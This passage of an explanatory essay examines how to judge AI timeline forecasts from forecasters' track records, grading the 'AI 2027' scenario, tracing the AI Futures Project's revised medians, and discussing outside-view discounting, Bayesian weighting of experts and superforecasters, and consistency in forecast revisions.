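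His wrong predictions were mostly about people. He expected the public to tire of chatbots, and he expected propagandists to use AI very effectively. He also underestimated what AI would do for science. In the story, AI helps design chips by 2024, but the effect is small, and AI does nothing like settling famous mathematics problems, as it did in 2026.

### Grading "AI 2027"

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) extended the method and added numbers. It follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, whose AI takes over programming and then all AI research during 2027, ending in superintelligence.

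The title *AI 2027* misled many readers about the forecast. In a note added in November 2025, the group explained that 2027 had been its mode, or most likely year, and that its medians were later. The two differ whenever a forecast has a long tail of late dates. For example, a forecast might give 10% to 2026, 20% to 2027, 15% to 2028 and 10% to 2029, and spread the rest thinly over later years. Its mode is 2027, but its median is 2029, when the total passes 50%. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander suggested reading the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario".

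Eli Lifland's group did not expect every detail of AI 2027 to come true. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), he recalls that they gave perhaps a 10% or 20% chance to the particular goals that the scenario's fictional AIs develop. A scenario with dozens of such details is almost certain to get at least one wrong, so judging the whole thing true or false would be useless.

The group instead asked how fast events were moving compared with the story. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) gives each measure a pace multiplier. A value of 1 means that reality is keeping up with the scenario, 2 means it is moving twice as fast, and 0.5 means half as fast. The results for 2025 varied widely:

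| Measure | In the scenario | In reality | Pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85%, from 72% | 74.5% | Far behind |
| 80% time horizon for coding | Group's April 2025 model | Close to the model's central path | 1.04 |
| OpenAI's annualized revenue, end of 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion | Slightly ahead |
| Leading company's value of $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 | Well behind |
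| How much AI speeds up AI research | Rising through 2025 | Near the scenario's starting level | Behind |
| Computing power | Rapid growth | Mostly as predicted | About 1, except perhaps the largest training run |

Overall, the group put progress at roughly 65% of the predicted pace, based on an average of the categories. The 15 individual predictions have a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, but seven of them are about computing power, which the group thought deserved less weight.

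The time-horizon result also depends on which prediction counts. The group had published a graph with an error, and actual progress was only 0.66 times as fast as that graph predicted. A strict judge would use 0.66, because the public saw that curve. The research speed-up was behind the forecast mainly because the group had since lowered its estimate of how much AI was helping at the start.

Most of the scenario's descriptions proved accurate. Shopping and booking agents appeared but few people used them, while coding agents quickly became popular. The group had expected the leading company to be three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but it judged the actual lead to be zero to two months. It admitted that some of its correct predictions were easy, since AI companies were already writing rules for their models' behaviour when the scenario came out. One reader complained that the group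 had assessed the size of the lead without naming the leading company.

To get new dates, the group stretched the scenario's calendar. If r is the pace multiplier, an event that the scenario places n months after its publication in April 2025 will take this many months:

n ÷ r

In the scenario, AI advances from automated coding to superintelligence during 2027, 21 to 33 months after publication. Dividing those figures by 0.65 gives 32 to 51 months, or late 2027 to mid-2029. The group then allowed for slower growth in computing power and staff, which moved the range to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

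Before the allowance for slower growth, the choice of average shifts the start of the run by about a year. A pace of 58%, the low end of the category averages, puts it in spring 2028, while 84% puts it in spring 2027. The category average also gives a valuation the same weight as a measure of ability, although a valuation is a poor guide to when AI will automate research.

The group graded the scenario again in August 2026, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026). Progress had risen to between 70% and 90% of the scenario's pace, and a pace of 75% would bring automated coding in mid-2027. This grade is not strictly comparable with the earlier one, because the group had dropped the mid-2025 benchmark predictions, including the very poor result on SWE-bench. The scenario's chapter on early 2026, about the automation of coding, had been accurate. The next chapter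 predicted that China would merge its AI companies into a national effort by the middle of the year, which did not happen, and the public took less notice of AI than the group had expected.

By November, Lifland and colleagues estimated that AI's contribution to the speed of research was five months ahead of the scenario. This shows the main weakness of stretching the scenario's calendar, which is the assumption that reality will stay the same fraction behind. The scenario's later events depend on AI speeding up its own development, so an early speed-up can make up for a slow year.

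Naam reaches nearly the opposite conclusion from other data, calculating that the scenario overstated the length of real research tasks AI can do by a factor of more than 100. The two results can both be true, because the group measured its time horizons on METR's tasks and had warned that real work might be much harder. So a scenario can be on schedule by the measure its writers chose while AI is still far from doing the work it describes.

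### Later dates in 2025, earlier dates in 2026

The AI Futures Project has published its members' forecasts in unusual detail, which makes it possible to follow the revisions. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) lists medians for AI that matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The last two rows come from later updates:

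| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2020 | About 2050 | Not recorded |
| August 2021 (Lifland: during 2021) | 2029 | 2060 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July–August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |
| November 2026 | 35–65% chance before 2028, across the group | Same range |

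The forecast dates moved later during 2025 for several reasons. Lifland added two years in July after corrections to the group's model and a METR trial in which experienced programmers worked more slowly with AI tools than without them. He added two more years in November after early results from the new AI Futures Model. Kokotajlo said events were moving somewhat more slowly than in the scenario.

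In April 2026 Kokotajlo and colleagues reversed course and moved these medians about a year and a half earlier. Newer models had kept to the fast time-horizon trend, and Anthropic's coding agent was earning more than $2.5 billion a year nine months after its release. Lifland's median for an AI that replaces a company's programmers moved from early 2032 to mid-2030.

The August update changed the dates only slightly. Kokotajlo was struck that three ways of estimating when coding would be automated, based on time horizons, coding speed-up and revenue, gave almost the same answer, and the group felt somewhat more confident. Until then, some members had allowed for governments slowing AI down in their forecasts, while others had not. From then on, all the forecasts assumed that AI would advance as fast as was technically feasible, so the earlier rows of the table may not be quite comparable with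 the later ones.

That confidence lasted less than three months. In August, Kokotajlo, who expected a superhuman AI researcher soonest, had given only even odds of one arriving before 2029. After METR's report on Anthropic, every member of the group expected one in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown. The agreement among the three methods had been weaker evidence than it looked because all three started from recent progress in AI, so none could be used to predict that progress was about to speed up. Two ways of forecasting the cost of solar panels tend to miss together for the same reason.

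Kokotajlo's medians look steadier over a longer period. Since August 2021 they have stayed between 2027 and the end of 2030, while Lifland's moved from 2060 to the early 2030s. If the milestone arrives within the next few years, Kokotajlo's forecasts will have been close for most of a decade. If it doesn't, they will have kept placing the milestone a few years away, as many forecasts since the 1950s have done.

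### How critics read the delay

When the group published its new model in December 2025, many newspapers reported that it had pushed back its forecasts. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* said that autonomous coding had moved from 2027 to the early 2030s, and gave 2034 as the new date for superintelligence. The article compared the old most likely year with output from the new model. The group's website also initially showed results with Lifland's settings, which reporters mistook for Kokotajlo's view. On a like-for-like basis, Kokotajlo's median for AI that matches top experts had moved by two to three years since April 2025.

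Some experts saw the delay as part of a wider shift toward later forecasts. Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*, relaying a Guardian story, quotes Malcolm Murray, who helped write the International AI Safety Report. He said that many people had pushed their dates back over the past year as they realised how uneven AI's abilities were. He argued that AI would need many more practical skills for a scenario like "AI 2027" to happen, and that real-world inertia would delay any complete change in society. Gary Marcus had already called the scenario a work of fiction.

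The later reversal makes the delay much weaker evidence that short timelines were collapsing. Much of the delay came from repairs to the group's own model, which exposed poor earlier reasoning but provided little evidence about AI. Anyone who counted the group's 2025 change of mind against short timelines should count its 2026 change in their favour, or ignore both and look at the underlying evidence.

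Murray's argument about inertia still holds, because it concerns how quickly society changes, and a company can speed up its research long before most workplaces change. The reversal also depends heavily on one report about one company. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* describes a debate that the report did not settle. Luis Garicano and Alex Imas find that each unit of AI progress takes more resources than the last, which makes runaway progress less likely. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel replies that AI research resembles mathematics, where AI went from failing at simple sums to solving a Millennium Prize problem in about three years.

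thezvi criticises the group from the other side. He thinks that people who changed their forecasts in November were mostly catching up with what Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying for months, and should not have needed METR to confirm it. He also worries that some of them have now gone too far, and are treating superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome when it is only a serious possibility.

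## How forecasters use a track record to judge AI timelines

Most people who read that AI may take over AI research in 2027 have to decide how far to trust the forecaster, because few will rebuild the model behind the date. The forecaster's track record can help, but there are several ways to use it, and they can give very different answers.

### Discounting for past hype

The simplest way to use a track record is to move every forecast date later. Since the 1950s, people have predicted human-level AI within a generation, and those whose dates have passed were wrong, so today's forecasters are probably too optimistic as well. This works only if the old forecasts were typical of what informed people believed at the time, and if whatever made them wrong still affects forecasts today.

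To find out how widespread early optimism about AI was, Muehlhauser (2016) read histories of the field and traced famous predictions to their original sources. Hype did peak from about 1956 to 1973, but people often exaggerate it. In a passage Muehlhauser dates to 1960, Herbert Simon predicted that machines would be able to do any work a man can do within twenty years, but he also expected people to keep an advantage in jobs such as operating earth-moving equipment. The magazine article that quoted Marvin Minsky as expecting human-level AI in three to eight years also got Alan Turing's first name wrong, calling him "Ronald", which casts some doubt on the quotation.

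Many experts were more cautious than the famous quotations suggest. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, 27% expected human-level AI within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years and 42% later than that. The median answer therefore fell between 1992 and 2022, which was also too early, but by much less. Claude Shannon, one of the four who proposed the Dartmouth project, wrote in 1963 that machines smarter than people were a long way off, if they ever came.

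After the early 1970s, few experts discussed human-level AI as a medium-term prospect. A collection of 65 published forecasts includes only three made between 1971 and 1992. About 70% of the collection comes from the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit circle of futurists from the 1990s, and people one interviewer questioned in 2011 and 2012. The record of failed forecasts therefore reflects a few groups more than the whole field.

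A common reply to discounting today's AI forecasts because early ones failed is that the early forecasters' computers were far too weak. In 1961 Minsky said he doubted that an IBM 704 with more memory could be as intelligent as a person in fairly broad areas, but he still thought it possible. A Samsung phone from 2015 does arithmetic 2.9 million times faster than the IBM 704. If the old forecasts failed for lack of computing power, their failure is weak evidence about forecasts made today.

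A lack of computing power is a good explanation for the failed forecasts of the 1960s, but it doesn't explain the whole record. Hans Moravec allowed for computing power, and when the hardware he expected arrived, nobody could make it think. Most of Ray Kurzweil's predictions for 2019 failed despite modern machines. Someone who thinks forecasters usually underestimated how much work remained after an impressive demonstration should still discount AI forecasts somewhat.

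Armstrong and colleagues call this kind of reasoning the outside view, in which the forecaster groups past cases together and expects the same pattern to continue. They cite evidence that it improves accuracy in at least some fields, but note that people rarely justify the grouping. For AI timelines, the choice of group largely determines the forecast. The best-known early forecasts of human-level AI gave dates that were too soon, while most forecasts of AI's abilities since 2022 have been too late. Anyone who had adjusted Ajeya Cotra's 2020 forecast to correct for those early errors would have moved its median of 2050 even later, when most forecasters now think 2050 was already far too late.

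A forecaster can make the discount explicit by asking how likely it is that today's forecasters are repeating the old mistake. Suppose a milestone has a 50% chance of arriving by some date if they are not and 5% if they are, and the chance that they are is 30%. The discounted forecast is:

0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.05 ≈ 0.37

In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, Scott Alexander gives a 50% chance that AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs will exist by 2034. He keeps a 25% chance for dates after 2045, partly in case he is wrong about everything and partly out of respect for the outside view.

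### Weighting forecasters by what they predicted

Instead of adjusting every forecast, a reader can give more weight to forecasters who did better. Bayes' rule gives the size of the change. For two forecasters, A and B:

new odds on A = old odds on A × (A's probability for what happened ÷ B's probability for what happened)

The benchmark questions from the 2022 tournament make a convenient example:

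| Benchmark | Experts | Superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.30 |
| MMLU | 25% | 7.2% | 3.47 |
| QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.16 |

The product of the ratios is about 17 to 1 in favour of the experts. A reader who started with even odds on which group understood AI progress better would now be almost 95% sure it was the experts.

That multiplication is correct only if the results are independent, meaning that learning the MATH result would not have changed a forecaster's mind about MMLU. But better language models produced all three results. In the extreme case, a single hidden fact (whether language models would improve quickly) settles all three questions. If experts had given quick improvement a 26% chance and superforecasters 10%, the MATH result would favour the experts by 2.6 to 1. Both groups would then know that progress is quick and fully expect the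 other two results, so those results would each have a ratio of 1 and the total would stay at 2.6 to 1.

If the three results count as one shared surprise, the real ratios also give about 2.6, their geometric mean (the cube root of 17). Even odds would then become 72%, a mild preference instead of near-certainty. The right figure is between 2.6 and 17. If each pair of results has a correlation of 0.5, three results are worth about 1.5 independent ones, and the ratio is roughly 2.6^1.5, or 4 to 1. To get a better estimate, the organisers would have had to ask what people expected on MMLU given each possible result on MATH.

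The mistake grows quickly when a fourth result is added. Experts gave AI an 8.6% chance of a gold-medal performance at the Mathematical Olympiad, and superforecasters gave it 2.3%. Including this result raises the figure from 17 to about 65 if the results are treated as independent, but only from 2.6 to 2.8 if they are treated as a shared surprise.

The weights also depend on which questions a reader counts. Over all 38 resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and the Forecasting Research Institute found that the best and worst groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart. A reader can reasonably look only at AI questions when judging AI timelines, but should decide to do so before seeing which group was more accurate on them.

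Weighting forecasts can't correct an error that all the forecasters share. The experts gave a 9% chance that Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists, and the superforecasters gave 1%. Equal weights give 5%, while weights favoring the experts by 2.6 to 1 give 7% and by 17 to 1 just under 9%. No weighted average can exceed 9%, even though both groups underestimated AI on all the benchmark questions.

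### Whether short-range accuracy carries over

Most scored forecasts cover a year or two, but many AI timelines cover decades. In 2019, Muehlhauser tried to find out whether anyone can forecast that far ahead. He noticed that most arguments on the subject were lists of anecdotes about successful or failed forecasts. The ideal study would compare several methods on many questions and wait at least ten years for the results, so he looked for old forecasts instead and commissioned a new analysis of some of them.

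Muehlhauser learned little from old forecasts about how well people can predict the distant future. The forecasts were vague and lacked probabilities, and their makers had little reason to be accurate. As far as he could tell, nobody connected with even the best-known long-range studies ever went back to check them. Almost none of the studies could show why one forecaster had done better than another. In the Good Judgment Project, the tournament that identified the first superforecasters, most questions were about events one to six months away. He concluded that it was still unclear whether long-range forecasting is feasible.

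*Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) provided better evidence. In 1988 and 1997, Philip Tetlock asked small groups of 13 and 34 people how likely each of about 20 countries was to declare itself a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also forecast changes to national borders, and by 2022 the outcomes of both groups' forecasts were known.

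Specialists in nuclear proliferation beat other forecasters, with an average Brier score of 0.034 against 0.057. They also raised fewer false alarms. When they gave a country more than a 50% chance of proliferating, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for the others. They even beat a formula that was given the actual frequency of such changes, which no forecaster could have known in advance. Specialists in border disputes did no better than other forecasters, scoring 0.097 against 0.092, and errors on borders grew two and a half times as fast as errors on proliferation as forecasts looked further ahead.

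Tetlock and colleagues' results show that some people can forecast some things 25 years ahead. The results also suggest that accuracy lasts better at long range in subjects where experts already have an edge at short range, though this is based on comparing only two subjects. Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge that they chose slow-moving questions in a quiet period to give forecasters a chance. Only three countries changed their nuclear status. AI moves much faster than nuclear proliferation, so the study is weak support for anyone's AI timeline.

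The study also shows how fragile a good record can be. In 1997 the proliferation specialists gave nuclear war within ten years a 5% chance on average, and the others gave it 13%. There was no war, which favours the specialists by 0.95 to 0.87, or about 1.1 to 1. A war would have favoured the others by 13 to 5, or 2.6 to 1. Similarly, someone who gives AGI a low chance each year gains a little credibility in every year without it, but loses a lot at once if it comes.

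Both groups put the chance of nuclear war within 100 years at about 40%, so knowing who had been more accurate did not help with that forecast.

In the 2022 tournament, experts and superforecasters did disagree about the long term. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median expert gave human extinction by 2100 a 6% chance and the median superforecaster 1%. The two groups had four months of discussion, with money on offer for persuading others. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially changed the other's views.

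After the 38 short-range questions resolved, the researchers checked whether the more accurate participants leaned towards one side. The correlations between accuracy and views on long-term risks were all close to zero, so the track records didn't settle the argument. This doesn't show that short-range skill is irrelevant. The groups differed little in accuracy, and many of the questions were about things like hydrogen prices, so the test could easily have missed a real link. The test also concerned views on risk, and someone can expect AGI soon without expecting it to kill people.

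The tournament is also hard to treat as a contest between experts and superforecasters because the experts who stayed may not have been typical of their fields. About 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of effective altruists, a community that takes the risks of AI unusually seriously, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. One commenter on the announcement pointed out that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. The institute plans to compare accuracy again using questions that resolve in 2030 and 2050.

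### Finding the part that failed

A forecast may get the date wrong because the trend changed, a condition failed, or the forecaster misjudged how the trend relates to the milestone. The wrong date alone isn't enough to identify the cause, but someone who can identify it can correct that part of the forecast and keep the rest.

Cotra's 2020 model is a good case, because its inputs can already be compared with events:

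| Part | Assumption in 2020 | Evidence since | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trend | Effective compute grows 3.6-fold a year | It grew 10.7-fold | Use the measured rate |
| Condition | No outside event halts progress | None has | None |
| Link to the milestone | Biology indicates how much computation transformative AI needs | Not yet tested, because no such AI exists | Leave it, with a wide margin |

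Cotra's low estimate of algorithmic progress accounts for about three quarters of the shortfall in the trend, measured on a logarithmic scale. Astral Codex Ten attributes the low estimate to her reliance on an image-recognition test that had become easy. Later research found that the measured speed of algorithmic progress can differ tenfold between easy and hard tasks, and frontier AI companies work on hard tasks.

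It matters which assumption a forecaster corrects. Suppose, as before, that AI needed a trillion times the effective compute of 2020, which would take 22 years at the assumed growth rate and 12 at the measured one. A forecaster who blamed the estimate of how much compute the milestone requires could also get 12 years, by cutting that requirement about 370,000-fold and leaving the growth rate alone. But this model would still assume 3.6-fold annual growth, so its compute forecast would be too low again the following year.

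Moravec's forecast needs the opposite treatment because its mistake was in the assumed link between hardware and AI capability. His hardware trend was slightly too slow, so correcting it would only have produced an even earlier date.

Hindsight can distort these judgments. In Astral Codex Ten's *Mis-estimating one parameter can ruin the whole project*, a reader suggests that social pressure may have more or less fixed Cotra's date in advance, in which case no single input explains the error. The pseudonymous critic nostalgebraist did say at the time that the estimate for algorithms was poorly supported, but he took this as a reason to trust the dates less, not to expect AI sooner.

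Tetlock and colleagues describe how people on both sides of the argument about long-range forecasting protect their views. Believers can blame a bad result on untrained or unmotivated forecasters, and sceptics can call a good one luck. AI forecasters also have many ways to explain away a miss. Tetlock and colleagues propose that the two sides agree beforehand how far each possible result should change their minds, and stake their reputations on doing so. Similarly, when a forecast's error is attributed to its inputs, the corrected forecast should make a new claim that could fail. For example, correcting the inputs to Tom Davidson's version of Cotra's model gives a date of 2030, which will be easy to check.

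Correct forecasts need as much examination as wrong ones, because a forecast can be right for reasons other than those given. Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that AI would come sooner than Cotra's model predicted, partly because researchers would find a new approach that made her calculation irrelevant. He seems to have been right that her dates were too late. As of early 2026, however, no such approach had appeared, and progress had come mostly from the growth in computation that she described, so he deserves credit for the earlier date but not yet for that part of his reasoning.

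### Reading revisions

When a milestone is still years away, a forecaster's changes of mind are most of the record there is. A consistent forecaster can't expect their next change to be upwards, or downwards. Suppose someone gives a milestone a 40% chance by 2030, and a coming report will move them to either 60% or 30%. The two possibilities have to average out to 40%:

⅓ × 60% + ⅔ × 30% = 40%

A forecaster who thought the report had more than a one-in-three chance of being good news should already have had a forecast above 40%. So a forecaster who keeps revising in the same direction has probably been reacting too slowly to evidence they already had.

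A short streak of forecast revisions in the same direction proves little. If upward and downward revisions are equally likely, three in a row will go the same way one time in four. They need not be equally likely, since a forecaster waiting for a rare breakthrough will make many small downward revisions and an occasional large upward one.

Dates are harder to interpret than probabilities, because a median can move later for a good reason. If a forecaster gives a milestone a constant 3.4% chance each year, the median is always 20 years away. Every year without the milestone then moves the median a year later, even though the forecaster has made no mistake. I. J. Good's predicted dates moved faster, by 16 years in eight. In 1962 he guessed 1978 for an explosive growth in machine intelligence, and in 1970 he guessed about 1994 for an ultraintelligent machine.

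The median forecast in the AI Impacts surveys has moved earlier every time, which suggests that researchers as a group adjusted too slowly, though the surveys did not all ask the same people.

In 2025 the AI Futures Project moved its forecast dates later, and in 2026 it moved them earlier. Kokotajlo and colleagues subtitled their April update "We told you we'd be updating in both directions!" Reversals like this are a good sign of consistency, though a consistent forecaster can still be wrong.

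Readers can also judge a revised forecast by checking which inputs changed. Daniel Kokotajlo's April revision shortened the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 and lowered the required horizon from three years to one. In a simple exponential extrapolation from two hours, the original inputs give a wait of 64 months. The shorter doubling time reduces it to 46 months, and adding the lower requirement reduces it to 40. About three quarters of the change comes from the doubling time. A reader who distrusts his judgement about the requirement can use the 46-month figure.

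Large swings need not be errors either. Because a consistent forecaster's changes are unpredictable, there is a rule for how big they should be. From a starting probability p, the squares of all the changes up to the day the question resolves should add up, on average, to:

p × (1 − p)

If a forecaster starts at 30% and updates rationally, the squared changes in the forecast should add up to 0.21 on average by the time the question resolves. A single jump from 30% to 60% contributes 0.09, less than half of that total. A forecaster who moved back and forth between 30% and 60% several times on the same question would be reacting too strongly.

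In November 2026, Eli Lifland's median forecast for the arrival of a superhuman AI researcher moved from about 2030 to 2027 after METR's report on Anthropic. thezvi argues that anyone who changed their forecast greatly because of the report had made a mistake beforehand. Some of the evidence was already public. Six weeks earlier, in its documentation for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic had estimated that progress was at least 1.5 times as fast, while the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. But a large revision doesn't prove that the earlier forecast was a mistake. An outside assessment is better evidence than a company's account of its own progress, so a reader could reasonably have changed their forecast a little after Anthropic's estimate and a lot after METR's report.

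People who revise their forecasts also tend to do better in short-range forecasting. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* reports that the best forecasters in the project's tournament spent more time deliberating and updating their forecasts.

### Current evidence against the record

thezvi goes further and doubts that the record matters much. "Past predictive failures are not what is important," he wrote in November 2026. "What matters is what happens next." If a company showed an AI running its research for a month without help, nobody would need to know what Simon expected in 1960. Direct evidence about the present should outweigh old errors made by other people about other machines.

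The evidence that moved people in November was less direct, and Anthropic had withheld the most important part. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that even Cotra, who is among the most alarmed, agreed that the debate urgently needs more and better concrete evidence. Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking for himself, saw a reasonable chance of a disaster within six months that would kill very large numbers of people or overthrow the government. The article describes his view as an outlier even among people who worry about such disasters.

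Readers who can't check the evidence depend on the judgement of those who interpret it, and a track record is evidence about that judgement. Suppose a reader gives a milestone a 30% chance in 2027. A report then appears that had an 80% chance of appearing if the milestone is coming and a 20% chance if it isn't. If the reader trusts the report completely, the forecast rises to 63%. But suppose the source's track record suggests an even chance that the report is uninformative, meaning it would have appeared half the time whether or not the milestone was coming. The likelihoods then become 65% and 35%, and the forecast rises only to 44%, so the track record removes more than half of the report's effect.

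Forecasters who agree to follow current evidence can still disagree about which evidence to follow. Naam also urges people to change their minds when new data comes in, and concludes from OpenAI's and Google's internal figures that forecasts of imminent superintelligence are badly wrong.

thezvi himself says that a plan which fails if superintelligence doesn't arrive in 2027 is a bad plan. Lifland's dates, which moved later in 2025 partly because of a single trial and then earlier again, are another reason for caution. Yet the record is no better as an argument for standing still, since people who waited for more proof after 2022 mostly ended up with dates and benchmark forecasts that were too late. thezvi is right that new evidence should move a forecast, but when outsiders can't inspect it, the record should help decide how far.
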